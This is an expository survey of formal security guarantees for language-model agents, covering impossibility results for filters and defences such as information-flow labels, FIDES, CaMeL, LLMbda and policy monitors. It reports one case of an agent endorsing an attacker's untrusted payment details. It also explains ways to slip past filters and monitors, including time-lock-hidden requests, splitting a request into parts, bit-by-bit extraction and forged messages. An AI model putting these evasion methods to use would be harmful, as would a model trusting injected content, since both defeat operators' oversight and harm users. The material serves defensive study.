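A proof can cover infinitely many inputs without listing any of them. For example, n² + n is even for every whole number n, because it equals n × (n + 1) and one of two neighbouring numbers is always even.

David C contrasts language models with the parameterised query, which has a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a bookshop's website uses one to let visitors search by author. The website's program sends the database a fixed command with a placeholder for the author's name. The database works out the command's structure before the placeholder is filled. The visitor's text arrives separately, and the database only compares it with the names it has stored.

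To prove that the text never acts as a command, a programmer has to check that it never reaches the part of the database that interprets commands, and that the part that compares names does nothing but compare them. Neither depends on the text's length or content. The guarantee doesn't cover other programs, so SQL injection becomes possible again if one of them later pastes the same text into a command.

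Programmers call a fact like this an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step of the program. The invariant here is that no part of the visitor's text has reached the command interpreter.

A language model has no known invariant that would serve the same purpose. Its attention layers let each token affect the numbers computed for later tokens, so the email influences the choice of tool. A useful agent needs this influence, because an email about a meeting should lead it to open the calendar. The developer would need a subtler invariant, perhaps that an email can supply facts but never goals. Nobody knows how to write that as a statement about the numbers inside a network. Training doesn't establish such an invariant, since it only adjusts the weights to improve results on examples. Verifiers use numerical bounds instead, but for language models these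 have covered only tiny regions of input.

The program around the model can still have an invariant. Garby and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that a form of noninterference holds for agent programs even when the attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs. The model in their theorem gives random responses.

### Can a long enough prompt bring out any behaviour?

Several theorems seem to show that guarantees about language models are impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can bring out any bad behaviour that training has made rare but has not removed. They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture,

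P = α × P_bad + (1 − α) × P_good

where α is the weight of the badly behaved component before any prompt. A prompt s changes the weights by Bayes' rule, and the odds of the bad component become

α/(1 − α) × P_bad(s)/P_good(s)

The attacker therefore wants text that the bad component would be much more likely to write than the good one. Wolf and colleagues assume that each sentence drawn from the bad component raises the natural logarithm of these odds by at least β on average. The number of sentences the attacker needs is then at most

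(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

Here ε is how close the model's average behaviour, scored from −1 to +1, has to come to the bad component's level. The length depends on the logarithm of 1/α, so making the behaviour much rarer adds little to it. Suppose α is about two in a billion, so that ln(1/α) is 20, and β is 5. Four sentences bring the odds of the bad component to about even, and a fifth raises its weight to about 99 per cent. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models.

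A test of the theory used a copy of Llama 2 13B trained to make disagreeable statements. When its sentences were given as prompts to the ordinary chat model, that model became disagreeable too after about three sentences. A standing instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. The bad component has to stay bad after every possible prompt and never come to resemble the good one. Nobody can extract such a component from a real model, so the retrained copy was only a stand-in. The theorem also concerns the average score of the next sentence, which doesn't directly tell us whether an agent will make a particular tool call.

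Greedy decoding doesn't remove the problem, because α describes the probabilities that the network computes, which don't depend on how the decoder uses them. Wolf and colleagues note that their prompts should also work with greedy decoding, since the model's whole distribution converges to that of the bad component. This argument is plausible but not quite a proof. If the bad component gives one particular refusal 10 per cent of the time and spreads the other 90 per cent over thousands of harmful answers, greedy decoding might still return the refusal.

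Sampling several answers and keeping the best-behaved one doesn't help much either. For n answers, it adds ln(n)/β sentences to the bound, or only 1.4 sentences for 1,000 answers in the example above. But the theorem doesn't apply when a grammar bans the delete tool, because the grammar reduces the probability of a deletion to exactly zero.

### Can a filter recognise every harmful output?

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers filters that judge what a model's output means or does. For outputs that are computer programs, the paper relies on Rice's theorem, which states that if a question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program.

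Amer and colleagues prove a version about a program's actions. For any program Q, one can write a new program that simulates Q without carrying out its actions, then deletes the user's files. The new program is harmful if Q finishes and harmless if Q runs for ever. A filter that judged all such programs correctly could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved no algorithm can do.

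All the programs in this argument are deterministic, so greedy decoding doesn't avoid its conclusion. Amer and colleagues write a model as M(x, r), where x is the prompt and r is the model's random draws, and assume that every string is a possible output for some x and r. An idealised greedy model that could repeat any text would meet this assumption without random draws. Making the filter random doesn't help either. If no algorithm can decide which outputs a rule forbids, every random filter has at least a 50 per cent chance of being wrong about some output.

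The unlimited range matters here. Glukhov and colleagues accept that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and outputs. If outputs have a maximum length, a table with the correct verdict for each one would be a perfect filter, although it would need 10^5,000 entries for 1,000-token outputs. A time limit also removes the theoretical obstacle. If a program has to stop within a minute, a filter can run it on the given input in a sealed environment and observe what it does.

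Glukhov and colleagues also prove a result for outputs of limited length. Suppose a user can tell the model to encode its answers, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can read. For any forbidden text and any harmless output, some code turns the first into the second, so a filter that blocks every possible encoding of a forbidden text must block everything. The proof relies on including every conceivable code, even useless ones. For example, a code designed to turn one particular secret into the word "thanks" helps only someone who already knows the secret. Ordinary ciphers are a more realistic threat, but their output usually looks like gibberish, which a filter could block.

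A user can also split a forbidden request into permitted parts. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment. Each of its functions can have legitimate uses, so a user could request them in different conversations and combine them. Even a filter that allows only two different replies lets a user obtain a forbidden text one bit at a time. A ten-digit account number would take 34 yes-or-no answers, since 2^34 is greater than 10^10.

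This kind of attack does not depend on sampling. A random draw would sometimes give the wrong bit, so greedy decoding might make the attack slightly easier. But the attacker needs to know how to combine the parts, which Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge may be the main difficulty.

### Hiding a request from a faster filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove limits on whether a fast filter can screen prompts for a slower, more capable model. These limits don't require infinitely many inputs.

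Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The creator multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. The creator can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after dividing by (p − 1) × (q − 1). For p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024, its remainder after dividing by 60 is 4, and the answer is 2^4 = 16. Someone who knows n = 77 but not its factors has to do all ten squarings. Real puzzles use numbers too large to factor and far more squarings. Cryptographers have not found a faster method in decades, but nobody has proved that none exists.

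In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that reading it requires solving such a puzzle. The result looks like random bits. A small language model then writes an ordinary-looking prompt, using these bits wherever it would normally draw random numbers. The target model, which Ball and colleagues design for this purpose, recovers the bits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter with much less computing time than the puzzle requires cannot reliably distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, so it has to let both through or block both.

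The proof requires innocent prompts to vary enough to hold the hidden bits. That variation comes from users, so it is part of the input x. The target model can recover and decrypt the request without drawing random numbers, so the theorem still applies under greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding does avoid another of their theorems, which concerns filters on the model's output. In the proof, a malicious model hides harmful content in the random choices it makes while writing, so the proof works only if the output is sufficiently random. Under greedy decoding it isn't. An operator with a trusted copy of the honest model could then rerun each prompt on a deterministic server and notice any difference, but that operator could simply use the trusted copy instead.

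Even with sampling, the output theorem has little bearing on simple rules for agents. Its proof constructs a new definition of harm that counts an output as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. No efficient filter can apply this definition, but a program can easily check whether an agent is about to email an address outside the company. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

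They also concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived, but reply that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses become real ones. They cite a 2016 attack in which someone stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed theoretical. The comparison is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that existing models contain anything like the hidden decoder.

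### When a true message and a false one look the same

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues informally that an attacker can make a false claim that would justify the requested action if it were true, for example by forging a message from the user. If the agent can't check the claim, it may receive exactly the same input whether the claim is true or false. This argument doesn't depend on cryptography or an enormous range of inputs.

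If the agent complies with probability q, it obeys the forged message with probability q and wrongly refuses the genuine one with probability 1 − q. These error probabilities add up to 1 for any agent, and making the agent deterministic only forces q to be 0 or 1. A digital signature could solve the problem by making the two inputs different. The paper says such identical pairs may not exist in every system, depending on what the agent can verify, but predicts that they will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

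### Changing the problem

Impossibility theorems usually concern the worst case, and practical filters may do much better on average. Amer and colleagues point out that their results set no minimum on the average error. For any fixed distribution of outputs, a finite list can include almost everything the distribution produces. A filter that passes only the permitted outputs on this list never lets a forbidden one through and rarely blocks a permitted one. Making the list may be impractical, but their results don't rule it out.

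Undecidability also does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers have verified a complete operating system kernel, the central program that controls a computer. A filter could likewise accept only programs that come with a proof of safety. It would reject many harmless programs, which is consistent with the theorem.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves that a defence that rewrites prompts cannot remove every vulnerability if it leaves safe prompts unchanged and its output varies continuously with the prompt. Safe prompts shade into unsafe ones, so a defence that leaves all the safe ones unchanged must also leave some borderline prompt unchanged. The freedom to refuse matters here too, because the result does not apply to systems that may reject a prompt.

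An operator can also narrow the inputs. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system that accepts only approved templates. Suppose a bank's assistant offers 20 questions, each with one blank that customers fill from a list of 50 options, for a total of 1,000 possible inputs. If the model is deterministic and nothing else in its input changes, testing each input once proves how it will respond to all of them.

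Determinism helps here, but the advantage disappears quickly as the number of possible inputs grows. A conversation of five such questions has 10^15 possible versions, and an assistant limited to these questions is already much less useful than one that reads ordinary email.

A system can restrict an agent's actions without restricting its inputs. Dongol proves that, within stated limits, an agent is secure for every behaviour of the model if it permanently loses its dangerous tools the first time it reads untrusted text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees every action and can stop each one in time. The monitor cannot exactly enforce a rule about what a message means. But if a program simulates Q and then tries to delete the user's files, the monitor can block the deletion when the program attempts it, without predicting whether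 Q will finish.

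## Which guarantees hold while the model stays random?

A monitor outside the model needs a rule for which actions to block. Information-flow control bases this rule on where data came from, not on whether an email looks malicious. The program around the model labels everything the agent reads, copies the labels to whatever the agent produces, and checks them before each tool call.

### Following the labels to a blocked call

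Suppose Alice asks her assistant to summarise her recent emails. In one of them, a stranger asks for a copy of a confidential contract. The model opens the contract and tries to email it to the stranger.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two-part labels that record whether data is trusted and who may read it. When several pieces of data are combined, the result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read the result.

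| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request | Yes | Anyone |
| The stranger's email | No | Alice, the stranger |
| Conversation after reading the email | No | Alice, the stranger |
| The contract | Yes | Alice, her manager |
| Conversation after reading the contract | No | Alice |
| The model's call to the email tool | No | Alice |

The program applies two rules before running the email tool. A call with consequences must have a trusted label, and data may go only to people allowed to read it. The call in the last row breaks both rules, so the program blocks it.

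The refusal does not depend on what the model wrote, even if the output disguises the contract or asserts that Alice has approved the transfer. Combining labels never removes a restriction, so the conversation stays untrusted from the moment the email enters it. Every tool call gets the label of the conversation that produced it, and the program refuses every consequential call labeled untrusted. In the notation M(x, r), the guarantee covers every email x and every list of draws r. The argument uses no probability and would still hold if the attacker wrote the model's output directly.

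The proof requires that the incoming labels are correct, that every route out of the system passes through the check, and that the checking program has no relevant bugs. These conditions concern ordinary software and its configuration, which people can inspect.

But the rule also blocks legitimate calls when nobody is attacking. If Alice had asked the assistant to send the summary to her manager, the program would have refused that call too, because the conversation contained an untrusted email.

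### Planning without reading the untrusted text

Costa and colleagues designed an agent called FIDES to avoid many of these unnecessary refusals. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can then decide to send "email 1" to Alice's colleague without reading the email. Its decision therefore stays trusted, and a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message.

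If Alice wants a summary, a second model with no tools reads the emails and puts its answer in another variable, an arrangement called the dual-LLM pattern. For some tasks, the planner must learn something from the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may allow this risk because the answer gives an attacker only one bit of influence over the plan.

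Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated agent tasks. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, by Costa and colleagues' count. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but they discounted these after finding that it counted blocked calls, actions the policy allowed and harmless changes to text as successes. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed with GPT-4o when nobody attacked them.

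| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The checks reduced the basic agent's average completion rate across the four groups from 84 to 42 per cent, and FIDES recovered 8 points of the loss. A stronger reasoning model, o1, used the variables better and completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks. Labelling was easier in the evaluation than it would be in practice, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks used. A company has to choose its labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

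In their introduction, Costa and colleagues say agents are susceptible to manipulation because models behave "stochastically and in weakly specified ways". Yet their security proof assumes a deterministic model and still relies on labels and checks, which would be unnecessary if determinism were enough to make the basic agent secure. The assumption also seems to be a convenience. The property they prove, explicit secrecy, concerns the direct movement of secret data along one sequence of steps at a time, and any sequence a sampling model produces could also have come from some deterministic model.

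CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the separation further. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a privileged model that writes a plan from the user's request and a quarantined model without tools that handles untrusted data. The plan is a program, and a special interpreter runs it, tracks where each value came from and applies policies before every tool call. Because the privileged model writes the program before seeing any results, it has to know their format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that the agents needed descriptions of each tool's output format to complete a reasonable number of tasks.

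Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) list six agent designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The simplest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models, so all six designs limit what an agent can do.

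### Noninterference for a random model

CaMeL was published without a proof that its flow tracking is sound, and the proof for FIDES covers one particular agent loop. Garby and colleagues wanted a theorem about any agent program, including programs that run code written by the model, so they designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved the theorem for every program written in it.

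Every value in LLMbda has a label, which in the basic version is a set that may contain U for untrusted and S for secret. A trusted, public value has the empty set as its label. Combining values combines their labels, so text made from a web page labelled {U} and a password labelled {S} has the label {U, S}.

A conversation with the model also has a label, which combines the labels of all its messages. The model's response inherits this label. If the response is code, LLMbda can run it, and everything the code computes has at least this label. Even an attacker who completely controlled the response couldn't use it to create a trusted value.

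Two commands keep conversations separate. "Fork" makes a temporary copy of a conversation, and "clear" empties one. A program can fork its main conversation, clear the copy, have the model read an email there, then return to the original. The main conversation stays trusted, and the result of reading the email is labelled {U}. A developer can use these commands to build the dual-LLM pattern in a few lines, or a different arrangement. Another command, "assert", stops the run if a value's label exceeds a stated limit. A payment tool can use it to reject an untrusted amount or recipient.

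A program can also reveal a secret through its choices. If it sends a public message only when a secret condition is true, anyone who sees the message learns the secret, even if the text is harmless. LLMbda therefore keeps a label for the decisions that led to the current step and stops a run that tries to write to a public conversation after a decision based on a secret. Garby and colleagues found gaps in an earlier design's flow tracking, and none came from sampling.

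The theorem concerns what an observer can see. Take an observer who sees only trusted values, and run the same program twice with inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts. Let μ_0(q) and μ_1(q) be the probabilities that the first and second runs finish with visible result q. Ideally, these would be equal for every q. Some runs never finish, however, because they go on for ever or a check stops them, and the attacker's text may affect how often this happens. The theorem therefore guarantees a slightly weaker property, that there is some function ω with

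μ_0(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ_1(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and sum_q ω(q) ≤ 1

Garby and colleagues call this termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. This means the two sets of results could be made identical just by letting more runs finish.

Suppose that with one email the agent pays a bill on 60 per cent of runs, pays nothing on 30 per cent and fails to finish on 10 per cent. With another email, the figures are 50, 40 and 10 per cent. The smallest possible ω uses the larger probability for each of the two results, paying and not paying. These add up to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the condition holds. If the second email instead gave 30, 60 and 10 per cent, the sum would be 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the condition would fail. The theorem rules out any LLMbda program with this second pair of distributions, provided the payment decision counts as trusted.

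If every run finishes, the two distributions must be equal. Otherwise, the distance between them (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is at most the average probability of not finishing. In the first example, the distance and this average are both 0.1. The guarantee is therefore weak for an agent that often fails to finish. If half of all runs failed to finish, the distance could be as large as 0.5.

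The proof constructs ω by defining a second way to run the same program. Whenever the computation reaches something the observer can't see, this version skips it and returns an empty value. The two inputs differ only in the parts it skips, so both produce the same distribution. Skipping also removes chances to get stuck, so every visible result is at least as likely as in the real program. This distribution can therefore serve as ω for both runs.

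About the model, the proof mainly needs to know that the same conversation always gives the same probabilities. These probabilities can be anything, so the theorem covers well-behaved models, hostile ones and models that always give the same answer. (A server on which other users' requests affect the rounding departs slightly from this assumption.)

Garby and colleagues wrote the language, its interpreter and all the proofs in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs. The theorems apply to the same interpreter that calls the model in use, so no one has to translate a verified design into separate, unverified code. The theorems still cover only the modelled system. Garby and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the current version, which is that all tools and data sources have to be part of the LLMbda program.

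### Fixing the random draws

All the randomness in the Lean interpreter comes from the oracle that supplies the model's responses, so we can work out exactly what would change if the oracle were deterministic.

Suppose first that the model always gives the same response to the same conversation, as it does with greedy decoding on a deterministic server. Each run then either finishes with one particular result or never finishes. The condition on μ_0 and μ_1 reduces to requiring that the visible results be the same if both runs finish, which Garby and colleagues prove as a special case. The labels are still just as necessary, and the checks apply the same rules.

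Fixing a random seed, by contrast, can introduce a leak. The oracle's answer may depend on how many times the program has already called the model, as it does when a sampler with a fixed seed uses its random numbers in order. Suppose an agent summarises a private document in a separate, secret conversation, and calls the model a second time if the document mentions a merger. It then asks the model for a greeting in a public conversation. Each call uses one random number, and the greeting is "Hello" if the number is below 0.5 and "Hi" otherwise.

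If the fixed numbers are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, a document without a merger uses the first number, and the greeting is "Hi". A document with a merger uses the first two, and the greeting is "Hello". Anyone who knows the seed can therefore tell from the greeting whether the document mentions a merger. With fresh random numbers, each greeting has a probability of one half whether or not there is a merger, so the greeting reveals nothing. Greedy decoding and a separate seed for each conversation also avoid the leak. The theorem is about the model's probabilities, so it doesn't cover an agent that reuses one known list of draws.

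### The banking tests

Garby and colleagues tested whether LLMbda is practical by using it to build an agent called Randori, which they ran on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori's model writes a program for the user's request and rehearses it with simulated tools. The agent runs the program on real data only after it works in rehearsal, so the model can correct its mistakes before any untrusted text can influence the program.

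Garby and colleagues ran nine attacks on each of 16 tasks, three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. The table also shows their own tests of CaMeL, some of which did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacked runs resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |
| Randori | Qwen3.7-plus | 75.0% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 432 of 432 |
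| Randori without overrides | Qwen3.7-plus | 62.5% | 432 of 432 |
| Randori without overrides | MiMo-v2.5 | 54.2% | 432 of 432 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

Randori resisted all but two of the 1,296 attacks. The two that succeeded used the same attack on the same task. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The payment tool rejects untrusted data, so the agent can do this task only by using an override called "endorse", which marks an untrusted value as trusted. In both cases, the agent endorsed the attacker's payment details.

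Since each combination ran three times with each model, the same attack must have failed once with GPT-5.2. Chance may have decided which runs the attack succeeded in, but it could succeed only because of the override. Without the override, the program blocks the attack every time, but it also blocks the user's legitimate request. No label can distinguish the attack from the request, because the real bill and the false one are both untrusted files that the user asked the agent to obey.

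Garby and colleagues proved in a separate theorem that overrides can do only limited damage. Endorsing a value can make untrusted data count as trusted, but it can't make secret data public, whatever the attacker writes. The model also chooses its overrides while planning, before it sees any untrusted data. A developer can limit them further by endorsing only values from a short list. If the list contains eight email categories, for example, an attacker who can choose among them controls at most three bits.

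The headline figure slightly overstates the labels' effectiveness. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so planning in advance was generally enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations are a better test, and on those Randori resisted the attack in 421 of 423 runs. The completion rates are also hard to compare precisely, because the margins of error are around 20 percentage points with only 16 tasks, and Randori enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. Still, CaMeL's large loss from policy checks is consistent with what happened to the basic agent in the FIDES tests.

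### Checking actions against a written policy

Labels record where data came from, but an operator may also want to limit how often an agent acts, in what order, and on which objects. Several systems from 2026 check each proposed action against a formal policy that can set these limits.

Wu and colleagues use a logic solver for this. A program translates the proposed action into a formula and combines it with the current state and the security rules. If the combination is contradictory, the action does not run. They prove by induction that the agent never reaches a forbidden state, whatever the model outputs, because the starting state obeys the rules and every permitted action leads to another state that obeys them. The proof assumes that the formula describes everything the action does, so a transfer with an unlisted side effect could break a rule without producing a contradiction. No attack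 succeeded in their tests, which covered two scenarios they had constructed themselves.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives a more detailed example of what a policy has to include. An agent must remove the private fields from a report and send the rest to Alice once. The policy requires the message to be public, the address to come from a particular directory, and the agent to make at most one attempt. A core program with proofs in Lean checks each call and deducts the attempt before the email tool runs, so a failed attempt counts too.

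The first version of this policy would also have let the agent send Alice unrelated public text. The developers had to add a rule that the message must come from the program that removes the private fields. Even then, an attacker could make that program process a different document, and preventing this required another rule. Shivakumar and colleagues note that the monitor can't enforce a requirement that is missing from the policy.

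Broadening a permission can also block an action that the policy used to allow. Suppose a policy lists permission to delete file B once, then permission to delete file A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. If the developer extends the B permission to cover either file, deleting A uses it up, and the agent can then delete A again but not B. *Agenra* includes a check for such losses. In tests, the check approved all 21 revisions that preserved the existing workflows and none of the 30 that broke one.

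Writing rules by hand is slow, so *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate written instructions into Cedar, a formal policy language. One program checks the result for errors and contradictions, and another language model judges whether it has the intended meaning. At runtime, an ordinary program enforces the policy, and no prompt can override it. But only a model's judgement supports the claim that the policy has the intended meaning.

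Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of a medical agent through the policy. Among runs in which the agent tried to change a record, the policy blocked all 99 adversarial ones, but also 253 of the 259 on ordinary tasks. Many of these may have been real violations, since the policy required the agent to get confirmation before making changes. The study measured how much of the policy could be enforced, not whether an agent could still do its work, and we can't tell from these figures alone whether the policy is good or simply blocks nearly everything.

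The monitor also has to detect what the agent does. If a coding agent runs a script that deletes files, a monitor that checks tool calls may detect only the request to run the script. *ActPlane* (2026) therefore enforces policies in the operating system. *Tether* (2026) reconstructs actions from the requests that programs make to the operating system and checks those actions against policies verified in Lean. It caught every violation in two benchmarks and wrongly flagged 2.3 to 5.0 per cent of permitted runs, but these figures include only runs whose actions it could model.

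A system can mix exact rules with uncertain ones. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy language for sequences of tool calls, in which some conditions are written in ordinary English and a language model decides whether they hold. The guarantee for such a condition is only as reliable as that model's judgment.

A deterministic check may also offer no guarantee. Saboo and Dong (2026) rightly warn in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that instructions in a prompt are not a security boundary, and they recommend enforcement outside the model. Part of their sample code searches prompts for a short list of suspicious phrases. This search always returns the same result for the same text, but an attacker can reword the text to avoid the listed phrases.

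### When the guarantee is only a probability

Bensalem and colleagues guarantee bounds on probabilities. Each bound depends on a stated assumption, and they call the result a probabilistic contract. They would prefer yes-or-no guarantees where possible, but argue that the model's non-determinism makes such guarantees ill-defined for the whole system. They also argue that sensors and surroundings are uncertain anyway.

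The first reason is too broad, because the guarantee that Alice's assistant won't send her contract is well defined, covers the whole agent and holds for every random draw. The argument works better for properties that nobody can write as an exact rule, such as whether a plan matches what the user meant. But a deterministic model would also misunderstand some instructions, so a developer would still have to estimate how often.

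The estimates are hard to obtain. Bensalem and colleagues point out that each step of a run depends on earlier steps, so standard statistical methods for independent samples do not apply. If several layers of protection use the same model, one weakness may defeat them all at once. Developers also have to repeat the measurements whenever they replace the model.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine such estimates without assuming independence. Suppose an agent is about to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives the first message a 45 per cent chance of containing confidential information and the second a 25 per cent chance. A monitor that blocks only messages above 50 per cent would allow both. The chance that at least one is confidential would be 59 per cent if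 they were independent, and could be as high as 70 per cent if they were not. The paper's monitor calculates an upper limit that holds however the messages are related, and blocks the call if that limit exceeds the operator's threshold.

The calculation is sound, but it uses classifier error rates measured on sample data. Solko-Breslin and colleagues have to assume that attackers can't affect these rates, for example because the classifier reads only trusted text. If an attacker can write a message that the classifier misjudges, the 45 per cent figure may be far too low, whether or not the classifier is deterministic.

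### Harm that the checks allow

An attack can succeed without breaking any rule. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss. If the agent plans its steps before reading the calendar, an injected instruction in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or call another tool. But it can still change what the email says, and the boss may believe it.

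The user may also receive false text. FIDES normally treats a reply to the user as harmless, so a malicious email could make the second model return an empty or misleading summary. If Alice then pays a false invoice because of the summary, no tool call has broken a rule. The operator could allow only trusted text in replies, but the assistant could then no longer summarise email from strangers.

Some information can escape through channels the labels do not cover. The FIDES proof excludes timing, the size of network messages, and anything an observer can infer from which tools the agent calls and in what order. An agent that contacts a lawyer's website only after reading certain documents reveals something about them even if it sends no secret data.

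Asking the user for approval can create a similar problem. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys injected instructions. Information counts as leaked only if the reference agent would not reveal it. In one example, Alice has to approve every email her agent sends. If her approval covers any use of the email tool, an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data before it sends her own reply.

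Approving the exact text prevents this. The monitor now allows the injected email only if the private data is identical to the reply Alice approved. In that case, the attacker receives the usual message one step early. An attacker who can measure the timing therefore learns whether the private data matches the reply. Dongol's analysis fixes the model's behaviour in advance, so this leak occurs without any randomness.
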